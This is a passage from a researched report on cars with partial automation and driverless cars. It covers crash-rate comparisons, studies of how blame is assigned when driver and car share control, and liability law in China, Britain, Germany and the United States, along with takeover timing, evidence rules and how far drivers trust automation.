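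An attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo's simulations include a model of one, who is unimpaired and watching the danger. Waymo says it cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while attentive and unimpaired. Teoh and colleagues distinguish between how people drive on average and how well a person could drive, and consider both worth studying. Someone who is always sober and careful can expect to gain less from a driverless taxi than Waymo's averages suggest. But a government choosing between support and replacement has to plan for ordinary drivers, who will still be tired or distracted in a well-equipped car.

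A fair test would compare all three arrangements in the same kind of car, with the same sensors, on the same streets at the same hours. A taxi company could randomly assign each trip to a driverless car, a person with Guardian-style support or a person supervising the automation, and count injuries to everyone involved. Random assignment would stop drivers from reserving the automation for easy trips, the problem that spoils Tesla's comparison. Private owners would need a separate trial, since professional drivers may behave differently.

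The size of such a trial depends on how well support works. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 95% confidence level, each group would have to drive roughly

7.84(a + b) / (a − b)²

million miles, where a and b are the two groups' injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, and its benchmark for human drivers is 3.77. If support reduced the human rate by a fifth, to about 3, some 5 million miles per group would be enough. If it reduced the rate to 1, each group would need about 120 million miles, which is less than half the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026.

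## Who is blamed when control is divided

Crash rates show how often each way of dividing control fails, but not who should be held responsible for a particular crash. When a person and a machine have both been driving, an investigator can ask what caused the crash, a psychologist can ask whom people blame, and a philosopher can ask who deserves the blame, and their answers may all differ.

Suppose a supervised car fails to detect a stationary lorry, and its driver, who is watching the road, brakes too late. Both the car and the driver contributed to the crash. People who read about it may blame the driver, who was at the controls. But if no driver could have stopped in time, blaming this one is unfair.

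### Knowledge and control

Moral responsibility usually requires knowledge and control. In a responsibility gap, nobody meets these conditions. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, count skill and opportunity as parts of control, and opportunity includes having enough time.

Someone can also deserve blame for an earlier choice. If a car's brakes fail the day after a garage has checked them, the driver did not know about the fault and had no control. If the brakes had been grinding for a month, the driver still had no control at the moment of the crash, but could have taken the car to a garage weeks before.

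A supervising driver only partly meets both conditions. They know from the manual that the system can fail, but not that it will fail on a particular bend. The steering wheel and brake always work, but they help only if the driver has time to use them.

### A failure two seconds before impact

Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, measured how much time drivers need to intervene. They put 32 people in a simulator with a supervised system that steered faultlessly for almost nine kilometres, then failed to hold a bend with a radius of 190 metres. Real systems have this weakness because a United Nations regulation limits their sideways acceleration to 3 metres per second squared, which allows only about 86 km/h on such a bend. The simulated car drifted across the centre line when an oncoming car was 2.75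 seconds from hitting it, and did not warn the driver until 0.35 seconds later.

Of the 32 people, one had already chosen to steer by hand. The other 31 all ended up in the oncoming lane, for an average of 1.91 seconds, although they were paying attention and had nothing else to do. Twenty-nine had their hands off the wheel, which the system allowed for up to 15 seconds at a time. Their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. Accident investigators normally assume 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, a range based on manual driving.

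Those times had a standard deviation of 0.37 seconds. If they followed a bell curve, nearly everyone would have been back in lane within 2.75 seconds, but about four in ten would still have been on the wrong side after two seconds. These estimates are rough because a closer car might have made people react faster, and a simulator doesn't steer exactly like a real car.

Failing to avoid a crash in two seconds is therefore weak evidence that a driver did anything wrong. A driver who was reading messages is more like the one who ignored the grinding brakes. They chose to take a risk and deserve blame for that, even if looking up would not have prevented the crash. Their blame for the crash itself depends on whether an attentive driver would have avoided it, and about six in ten attentive drivers might have done so here.

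### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people can play a similar role for machines. When a complex system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have helped. Headlines blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging and had left the reactor running.

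Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. The manuals for supervised cars similarly require the driver to catch whatever the system misses, so almost any crash the system causes is also a failure of supervision.

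Companies can encourage the view that the driver is responsible. After the fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, Tesla emphasised that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility", according to *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus the same year. Both companies promised to update their software, so Tesla evidently had some control over such crashes too.

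Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often it applies. The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, and the official inquiries criticised design or training as well as the people involved. Showing that blame was misplaced would require an independent way to work out how much blame each party deserved.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians' only sign that it had malfunctioned was patients' reports of pain. By the time the press covered the accidents, nearly two years after the first, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a well-publicised accident. The operator's position matters too, since the staff at Three Mile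 Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

On this account, a driver whose car fails without warning is in a worse position than the Therac-25 technicians, because the danger may be visible on the road ahead and people can always say that the driver should have seen it. Soon after the Tempe crash, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault.

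### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) reports five experiments on whether people blame the human more than the machine for the same mistake. In the main story, a car is heading for a pedestrian. The primary driver keeps going, the secondary driver fails to swerve, and the pedestrian dies. Some participants read about a human driver with a machine as backup, as in Toyota's Guardian, and others about a machine with a human supervisor, as in Tesla's Autopilot. They then rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale and, in the first three experiments, how far each had caused the death.

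The table shows how many more points the human received than the machine, and how many more the secondary driver received than the primary driver. The secondary driver had the last chance to act.

| Experiment | Participants | Extra points for the human | Extra points for the secondary driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four combinations of human and machine | 786 | 16.9 | −1.8 |
| 2. Human and machine together | 382 | 17.5 | −6.8 |
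| 3. The car must hit either one pedestrian or five | 389 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 4. The story looks like a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 | −0.1 |
| 5. As in 4, with a representative American sample | 2,000 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The human received more blame every time, but in the largest and most representative sample the gap was only 2.6 points, with the machine's score at about 66. This gives only modest support to Awad and Levine's warning that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers when both drivers err.

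Having a human in the car more clearly reduced the blame on the machine. In the second experiment, participants gave the car or its maker 75.6 points for failing to swerve when the car was fully automated, 59.5 when a human was supervising, and 48.5 when the machine was only the human's backup. This is close to what Elish describes, although these participants were paid volunteers from an online job site.

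In another version of the story, the primary driver is safely on course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. Participants then blamed whichever driver had swerved. In the first experiment, swerving raised a driver's blame by about 64 points, whether the driver was a human or a machine. A human seems to become a moral crumple zone only when they have also done something wrong.

The last column does not support the idea that people mainly blame whoever had the last chance to prevent the crash. The secondary driver received less blame than the primary driver in the first two experiments and slightly more in the third. In the last two, the difference was too small to be reliable. A more recent experiment, *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, varied a person's opportunities to intervene in a legal decision made with AI. It changed the person's authority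 and the AI's role at the same time, so it cannot isolate the effect of having the last chance either.

### Blame for a driver who was less able to respond

In Awad and Levine's stories the human fails to act, and readers aren't told whether the human could have acted. Beckers and colleagues tested whether people blame drivers less when automation has made them less able to respond. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each person read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn. Robyn's car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it doesn't recognise and signals Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn doesn't, and the car crashes. Depending on the story, Robyn has been watching the road, looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

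Respondents mostly blamed Robyn. In the researchers' statistical model, the car received about 65 points less blame than Robyn on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. Respondents understood that a distracted driver would be less aware of the road and less able to take over. But those who rated Robyn as less able did not blame Robyn less or the manufacturer more.

Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because they think responsibility should match ability. But people don't normally excuse drunk drivers for slow reactions, because the drivers chose to drink. Respondents may have thought Robyn likewise chose to stop paying attention. That explanation would fit the podcast and the news better than daydreaming, which Robyn didn't choose, yet respondents blamed Robyn about equally for both kinds of distraction.

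The study has other limits. The car asked Robyn to take over, so the result may not apply when a car fails without warning, and people might be more forgiving then. The respondents' median age was 25, and most had little experience with partially automated cars, which 137 never drove and another 64 rarely drove. Someone who has felt their attention drift while a car steered itself might judge Robyn differently.

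Other studies find that people judge machines more harshly. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that although people often blame artificial agents less than humans, they often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. The findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. People may blame a machine driving alone more than a person driving alone, yet blame the machine less than the person when both are in the same car.

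People also tend to hold humans less responsible as automation increases. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study by Zhai and co-workers in which this happened partly because the humans seemed to have less control. But it also cites research in which people held even the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible, because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm. Of the 46 automated-vehicle experts interviewed for *‘That’s just weird’*, 16 said that a car's fatal decisions really come from outside its AI, and several of them named its designers.

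### Whether agreeing to supervise makes blame fair

Many of Robyn's critics argued that Robyn had chosen to use a partially automated car and should have known what the manual required. Real drivers make a similar agreement. Suryana and colleagues report that Tesla warned early users that Full Self-Driving could make mistakes and told them to use it only if they would pay constant attention. A driver who dislikes these terms can switch the system off and drive. Supervision can sometimes work, since some drivers stay attentive when they have a reason to.

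The counter-argument is that agreeing to a task doesn't make a person able to do it. Someone might sincerely promise to stay awake for three nights, but it would be unfair to blame them for falling asleep on the third. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning to three crashes, including the Tesla and Uber deaths. The companies had stated clearly that a person had to watch the road and intervene. The paper concludes that the drivers were responsible for a task that research suggests people cannot be expected to do well. But the researchers had little information about what two of the three drivers were doing, so these crashes don't show that the drivers tried to supervise and failed.

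Paula and colleagues have better evidence that information alone is not enough. In a second test, the simulated car braked hard for no reason with a lorry close behind, and the driver could override the braking only by pressing the accelerator. Half of the 32 participants had read an information sheet, based on real manuals, that explained how to do this. Only seven people pressed the accelerator before the car stopped, and the informed group did no better than the others. Those who had read the sheet were about as well informed when they consented to supervise as a manufacturer could expect, but most could not use what they had read in time.

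Defenders of the consent argument can reply that people also make mistakes when they drive manually, and that this does not excuse every bad driver. The disagreement is therefore about how often a careful person would fail. A driver who misses an error that nearly all careful supervisors would catch has probably been careless, but if half of them would miss it, missing it is only weak evidence of carelessness.

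Drivers who agree to supervise the car can fairly be blamed for things they control, such as picking up a phone or hanging a weight on the steering wheel. A driver who notices their mind wandering can also switch the system off. It is much harder to justify blaming drivers for a lapse they didn't notice or a failure that left them no time to react. Manufacturers can foresee that many customers will stop paying attention, even if they can't predict which ones. They also decide how the car warns the driver and what it does if nobody responds. A customer's agreement to supervise doesn't remove that knowledge or control.

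### Whether drivers feel responsible

Dividing control may also change how responsible drivers feel. Psychologists use the term sense of agency for a person's feeling that they are causing what happens. They can ask people to rate this feeling, or measure it indirectly through intentional binding, in which people tend to perceive the time between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is.

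According to George and colleagues, earlier research shows that the sense of agency tends to fall as automation rises, and that people who don't feel they caused an action are less willing to accept moral responsibility for it. They use these findings to explain why supervising drivers might feel less responsible. This is a plausible inference from the earlier work, but their own simulator study, which compared shared with traded control, did not measure intentional binding or test whether agency falls as a car takes over more of the driving.

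The comments George and colleagues collected suggest that the amount of automation only partly explains how responsible drivers feel. One participant felt less responsible with traded control because they were not physically steering, but another felt less responsible with shared control when the wheel forced them into a movement. Others felt less responsible on a straight road or in light traffic. Overtaking made one person feel more responsible, and so did distrust of an unfamiliar system. Only one or two people made each remark, but the remarks suggest that keeping a driver's hands on a guided wheel won't always preserve a sense of responsibility.

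It is also unclear whether drivers who feel less responsible drive less carefully. George and colleagues found a weak link in the opposite direction under shared control, where drivers who reacted later to the car's failure felt more responsible. This link may be due to chance, because it was one of many exploratory comparisons. Participants also rated their responsibility after each drive, so a late and dramatic rescue may have made them feel more responsible.

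Crash reports from China seem to fit the worry better. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers reports from 2015 to 2025, which gave distraction as a factor in 28.7% of crashes involving cars with low-level automation and 9.8% of those involving other vehicles. Speeding and tiredness were also more common in the crashes involving automation. But the reports do not show how responsible the drivers felt, and the Tesla owners in the study by Suryana and colleagues show that people can become less ready to intervene while still accepting responsibility for a crash. Journalists may also look harder for a driver's mistake when the car was supposed to be helping, which is how a moral crumple zone would form.

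## Who is legally liable when control is divided

Even when blame is hard to assign, courts have to decide who pays for the injuries and whether anyone committed a crime. Most countries still apply laws written for human drivers, though a few have begun to add rules for cars that drive themselves.

### Four legal tools

A driver is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable driver would and someone is hurt as a result. The injured person usually has to prove both. Some countries make this easier for people outside the car. In China, according to the lawyers on Legal Daily's panel, two drivers split a loss according to fault, but a driver who hits a blameless pedestrian owes full compensation. Even a driver who did nothing wrong can owe up to 10% of the loss.

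Criminal law punishes more serious carelessness. Insurance can cover compensation, but a driver cannot insure against a prison sentence.

Under product liability law in China and the European Union, a maker must pay for harm that its defective product causes, even if it took care in making it. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult when the product is a driving system with millions of lines of code.

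Insurance can spare the victim that difficulty. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then reclaim the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. Any dispute about the software is then between the insurer and the manufacturer.

When a car only supports its driver, liability law puts most of the burden on the driver. With supervised automation, the driver can also be careless by failing to watch the system. In a driverless taxi nobody on board is driving, so claims go to the company or its insurer. Countries' laws differ most on Level 3, where the person may look away but must be ready to take over.

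| | Who answers for a traffic violation at Level 2 | At Level 3, while the system drives | At Level 4, with no driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (draft law) | The driver | The maker or importer | The maker or importer |
| Great Britain (2024 Act, not fully in force) | The driver | The company that vouches for the system | A licensed operator |
| Germany | The driver | The driver, but only for failing to stay ready or to take over | The car's keeper and a technical supervisor, each for their own duties |
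| United States | The driver | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |

### Convictions and new rules in China

Chinese courts have been strict with drivers who rely on assistance. In the guiding case described earlier, the court sentenced the drunk man who slept in the passenger seat to a month and a half in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan, although nobody was hurt. Legal Daily's panel says that if a Level 2 system runs a red light by itself, the driver still gets the fine and the penalty points, because the law has no way to transfer them to the carmaker.

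Economic Daily's *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* (2026) reports two convictions after fatal crashes. In May 2026 a driver named Wang was looking at his phone on a motorway in Zhejiang, with assisted cruise control set to 110 km/h. His car hit and killed a man who had stopped to rescue someone from an overturned van. Wang was sentenced to a year and nine months in prison and has to pay more than 2 million yuan. In March 2025, near Suzhou, a car with navigation assistance switched on killed a man who was putting out a warning triangle behind his broken-down vehicle. Its driver, Liang, received a suspended sentence of 11 months and paid more than 600,000 yuan on top of the insurance.

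The Suzhou court noted that the system could not recognise or avoid stationary obstacles. That counts against the driver, who was supposed to know the system's limits. But a lawyer for the family could argue that a car is defective if it steers itself at speed and cannot avoid a person standing in the road.

In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court confirmed that victims can make both arguments at once. Its opinion on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), guides lower courts until legislators pass more specific laws. Where no stricter rule applies, judges should assess fault by considering how autonomous the system was, what its developers could have done to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control what happened. According to Yicai's *读懂最高法新规* (2026), the victim can sue the driver and the maker together if a defect in a car with driver assistance combines with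 a driver's mistake.

The driver and the maker then each pay a share. Suppose a family's loss exceeds the insurance by 1.5 million yuan, and a court finds the driver 60% responsible and the maker 40%. The driver owes 900,000 yuan and the maker 600,000. If the court cannot determine the shares, each owes 750,000. Suing both matters most when the driver cannot pay, according to the court's official commentary, which Yicai quotes. But even then, the family in this example would recover only 600,000 yuan if the driver were bankrupt, because the maker doesn't have to cover the driver's share.

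The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which China's legislature first considered in August 2026, goes further for cars that perform the whole dynamic driving task. Beijing News' *道路交通安全法拟修订* (2026) explains that if such a car breaks a traffic rule while its automation is on, the police deal with the manufacturer or importer. A company that thinks the violation had nothing to do with the automation has to prove it. The manufacturer must also prevent people from switching the system on outside its operational design domain. Officials can order the manufacturer to suspend or recall a system they find dangerous, according to *Draft Revision*, an unofficial English translation.

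Drivers of cars with only driver assistance would stay under the ordinary rules. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, defends this division in *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (China Youth Daily, 2026). He argues that a person using assistance is still driving, but that it makes little sense to look for a driver's fault when the system was driving.

The draft says who answers to the police for a violation, but that doesn't settle who compensates the victims of a crash. The Ministry of Public Security has yet to write the detailed procedures for violations, and the State Council, China's cabinet, has yet to write those for insurance. MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives 26 September as the deadline for public comments, and Legal Daily still described the law as a draft in late November.

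The Supreme People's Court also left automated cars out of its rule on sharing liability between driver and maker. Zhang Li, a law school dean interviewed by Yicai, thinks this is because such a car has no driver. He adds that a person on board might still have a duty to supervise the vehicle. Whether that duty exists is the question that needs settling at Level 3.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person at Level 3 their own legal status, "user-in-charge", which covers anyone sitting where they could control the car while an authorised system is driving it. A user-in-charge cannot be convicted of an offence that arises from how the car drives. If the car follows a lorry too closely while they read a book, the regulator can fine the company that vouched for the system (the "authorised self-driving entity") or suspend the car's authorisation.

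Despite the immunity, a user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and is responsible for matters such as insurance. The immunity ends if the car requests a takeover and the time allowed for it runs out. But the Act requires that time to be long enough for a person to prepare, and the car must deal safely with someone who doesn't respond. For services with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties.

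A carmaker can obtain authorisation only if its cars meet safety principles that ministers must write. These principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver represented in most crash statistics. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) quotes similar wording from a standard proposed by China's regulators, which would require systems to match "a competent and attentive human driver".

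The British government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. It brought forward the permits for passenger services to 2026 so that companies could start pilots. However, the user-in-charge immunity does not yet protect private drivers.

### Germany keeps a driver and adds a supervisor

When Germany allowed Level 3 driving in 2017, the law continued to treat anyone who switches on the automation as the driver. Drivers may turn their attention away from traffic, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system requests it or when it obviously can no longer handle the situation. A driver who sleeps through a takeover request therefore breaks this duty, but one who misses a hazard that only the system was monitoring does not.

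German law makes the keeper of a car, usually its owner, pay for harm it causes regardless of fault, so victims do not have to wait for a court to decide who was at fault. For automated cars, legislators doubled the maximum for deaths and injuries to €10 million. The keeper's insurer pays and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

A 2021 law allowed Level 4 vehicles, which can operate without a driver in approved areas. Each must have a technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre remotely. The vehicle's keeper must also insure the supervisor's liability. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, so the law doesn't give them the impossible task of constant monitoring that supervising drivers have.

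### The Benavides verdict

In the United States, compensation depends mostly on state law, and the driver of a supervised car is responsible by default. TechSpot notes that California allows systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving, but drivers remain responsible when they use them. A Florida jury's verdict shows that the manufacturer may also have to pay.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it while his foot was on the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's speed control. The car went past a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

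Tesla argued that the driver alone had caused the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had not monitored drivers properly and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

0.33 × 129 ≈ $43 million

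The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

The verdict shows that a carmaker can be liable for how it designed and sold the system even if the driver was mostly responsible and was pressing the accelerator. The verdict does not bind other courts, however, and another jury might have divided the responsibility differently.

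### A traffic ticket for a car with no driver

Driverless cars raised a simpler problem, because they had no driver to ticket. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn, but could not write a ticket because state law allowed tickets only for drivers. Since July 2026 California police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice works more like a report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles than a fine, and the department can restrict the company's permit. Texas has treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences since 2017.

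An ordinary fine would be trivial for a large company, and a restriction on its fleet is a much stronger incentive. Federal rules may add other incentives. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that NHTSA is laying the groundwork for a national framework. After driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews, legislators introduced a bill that would set enforceable performance standards for the cars' operators.

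### A takeover request one second before a crash

The hardest case for all these laws is a car that hands back control just before it crashes. National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史* (2026) describes Chinese crashes in which a Level 2 system switched off about a second before impact. The driver was legally responsible throughout, but most people cannot begin to respond in that time.

The notice a driver needs can be estimated. A driver who takes t seconds to respond and then brakes at a deceleration of a will stop in time for a stationary obstacle only if the alert comes at least

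T = t + v / 2a

seconds before the car would reach it at its original speed v. At 110 km/h (30.6 metres per second), with a three-second response and braking at 7 metres per second squared, T is 3 + 30.6/14, or about 5.2 seconds. If the driver needs eight seconds to understand the scene, as in some of the research that worried Google, T is 10.2 seconds.

Whether a short warning excuses the driver depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road all the time, so their time to react starts when they could first have seen a lorry ahead, which may have been ten seconds before the alert. A Level 3 driver may be reading, so theirs starts with the alert. If the alert comes one second before the impact, they had no real chance to prevent the crash.

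United Nations Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which China's proposed standard draws on, reflects this difference. After a takeover request, the system must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins stopping the car. If a crash is imminent, the system must brake or swerve itself rather than just sound an alarm and switch off. Ten seconds is reasonable by the calculation above, though a driver who is slow to take over at 110 km/h could need slightly more.

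Chinese criminal lawyers disagree about how much to expect of the person in the driver's seat. Pi Yong, in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, holds that unless legislators create a specific offence, someone who does not take over, or takes over too late to change the outcome, has not committed a traffic crime. Wei Chao (2024), in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, also would not hold users liable, because they are entitled to trust the system, but would hold makers criminally liable for design defects even when nobody can explain the algorithm's decision. Guo Xuanchen (2025), in *自动驾驶汽车法律规制中“驾驶人”概念的重塑*, proposes that the law recognise two drivers: the company, which would have to keep the system working well, and the person, who would have to take over when asked and stay fit to do so. Under Guo's proposal, a person who got drunk before the alert would have broken their duty even if the alert came too late for anyone to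 respond.

### Who has to prove what

A victim who sues a carmaker often cannot prove a defect without data that the carmaker holds. Ji Xuehong, who directs a car industry research centre at North China University of Technology, told National Business Daily that the party with more information should carry more of the burden of proof. The draft Chinese law does this for traffic violations but not for compensation, where the Supreme People's Court's opinion lets judges order makers, sellers and operators to hand over complete and genuine records. The opinion sets no minimum warning time and does not treat a late switch-off as a defect in itself, so National Business Daily's headline goes too far in calling the dumping of responsibility on drivers at the last moment "history".

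The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is tougher on companies that withhold evidence. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Several kinds of record matter in a takeover case.

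| Record | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|
| When the system was on or off | Whether it was driving until just before the crash |
| What the sensors detected, and when | Whether the system could have braked or warned earlier |
| When and how the car requested a takeover | How much notice the driver had |
| Steering, pedals and the camera facing the driver | Whether the driver was watching and how soon they responded |

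A record showing only that the automation was off at the moment of impact can mislead by making the driver look solely responsible. NHTSA avoids this in its crash reporting by counting a system as involved if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. In the Tempe crash, the most revealing record was of what the sensors had detected and when.

China has required new connected cars to carry data recorders since January 2026, according to *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026). But a recorder is useful only if the victim can get the data. On Legal Daily's panel, a lawyer for the carmaker Geely advises drivers to save their dashcam video immediately after a crash, tell the maker that driver assistance was involved, and ask it to preserve its logs and any record of a takeover request. If the maker refuses, drivers can ask the police or a court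 to order it to comply. In the Benavides case, Tesla had said it could not find the crash data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car.

### Control, or the power to improve the system

These rules rest on two principles. One is that whoever controlled the car should pay, because they could have prevented the crash. The other is that whoever can improve the system should pay, because they can prevent the next one. Both principles make the same company liable for a driverless taxi. They also lead to largely the same result for a manual car, where the driver does nearly everything. They conflict for a supervised car, because the driver has legal control but only the maker can change the software.

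Their effect on carmakers can be put in simple terms. A company has a financial reason to fix a fault if

C < s × n × L

where C is the cost of the fix, n is the number of crashes it would prevent, L is the average loss in each, and s is the share of the loss that the company has to pay. Suppose that a fix costs $10 million and would prevent 20 crashes that each cause $1 million of harm. Society gains $20 million from it. If drivers pay for everything, s is zero and the company gains nothing. At the 33% share in the Benavides verdict, it would save $6.6 million, which is still not enough. The punitive damages raised Tesla's bill to about 1.9 times the victims' loss, and at that rate the company would save about $38 million. But companies cannot plan around punitive damages, which are rare and hard to predict. Recalls and lost sales also give them reasons to act.

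If liability follows control, the most profitable car may be one that does nearly all the driving while a person stays legally in charge. A carmaker that moved from Level 2 to Level 3 would take on liability for a car that might drive no better. This could help explain the popularity of "Level 2+", although when BMW and Mercedes-Benz dropped Level 3, they cited its limited benefit to customers and did not mention liability. The principle has one clear safety advantage, because it gives drivers a strong reason to watch the road.

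If the law holds liable whoever has the power to improve the system, carmakers have more reason to monitor drivers well, limit where the automation works and correct faults quickly. They also have reasons to raise prices or to withdraw features that prevent more crashes than they cause. A carmaker could leave out a better sensor for fear of having to pay for every crash the sensor failed to prevent. Drivers might take less care if they knew that the company would pay, though they would still risk injury and prosecution.

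Some laws already combine the two. In China the driver is liable for failing to watch, but Legal Daily's panel points out that a maker who discovers a defect after selling a car must warn customers or recall it, and is liable for any further harm if it does too little. The European directive makes manufacturers liable if a product becomes unsafe because they did not supply a necessary software update. In South Korea, Kim Jong-gap, a director of the national road traffic authority, wants courts to ask who held which role, authority and duty rather than who was driving. He told a National Assembly seminar that the maker's duties should include correcting defects quickly, according to iNews24's *자율주행차 사고 나면 누구 책임?* (2026).

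Such duties suit supervised cars because the maker and the driver learn different things. A driver whose car brakes late for a stationary lorry may think it was a one-off. The maker may have data from a hundred cars that did the same, and once it has seen that data, it can no longer say that only the driver could have prevented the next crash.

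## How the division of control affects trust

How a driver and a car divide control affects what the driver can learn about the car's limits, and so how well the driver is likely to judge how far to trust it. For example, a driver whose car has braked late for a lorry has to decide how far to trust the car on the next trip, usually without the manufacturer's data.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

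Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual could come to harm. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching the automation on or looking away from the road. People tend to rely on what they trust, but other factors also affect reliance. A driver may trust adaptive cruise control and still leave it off because the trip is short, or distrust the car but let it steer because they are exhausted.

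Attitudes and intentions can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo got worse during 2026, while their willingness to consider using it rose.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system, and their resulting reliance on it, match the system's reliability. Overtrust means trusting a system more than its abilities justify. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not notice a navigation system malfunction and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust is the opposite, and its harm is easier to overlook. Kraus et al. (2019) point out in *The More You Know* that a driver who distrusts good automation will keep driving even when the automation would be safer.

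A single level of trust is rarely right for everything a car does. A driver might reasonably trust the car to stay in its lane on a dry motorway but not to detect a stationary lorry in low sun. Lee and See call this specificity, and it matters more than whether someone is trusting by nature. In a 1993 experiment they describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 19%.

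### Twenty-five faultless commutes

Experience seems the obvious way to calibrate trust, but it can mislead. Suppose that a supervised car makes a serious error once in 1,000 kilometres and its owner's commute is 40 kilometres. The car will typically complete about 25 commutes, or two and a half working weeks, between errors. If the errors come at random, the chance of seeing none in n commutes is

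e^(−0.04n)

where 0.04 is the expected number of errors per commute. The chance is 37% after 25 commutes and 14% after 50, so five weeks after buying the car, about one owner in seven would have seen nothing go wrong.

A run without errors is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. As a rule of thumb, after D kilometres without an error, a driver can be 95% confident only that errors occur less than once every D/3 kilometres. After 25 commutes, that is once every 330 kilometres or so. An owner who drives 20,000 kilometres a year would need 150 years without an error to show, with the same confidence, that errors occur less than once every million kilometres.

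Drivers decide how much to trust a system much sooner. Beggiato and co-workers found in 2015 that new users' trust in adaptive cruise control settled after about three and a half hours of driving. At 80 km/h that is 280 kilometres, by which point three-quarters of the owners in the example would not have seen an error.

Other people's experience can also mislead, because faultless trips attract more publicity than ordinary ones. If a car made one error every 1,000 kilometres on average, about one in 77 trips as long as David Moss's 2,700-mile drive would still be free of errors. If 1,000 owners tried such a trip, about 13 would succeed, and the public would probably hear most about those 13.

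Seeing a failure lowers trust, though perhaps not for long. *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of Tesla drivers, found that those whose cars had behaved unexpectedly trusted Autopilot less, but that trust rose over time whether or not drivers had had such an experience. That rise may partly reflect who answered the survey, since drivers who lost trust in Autopilot may have stopped using it and not responded. After a software update, 25 good commutes with the old version are also weaker evidence of how the new one will drive.

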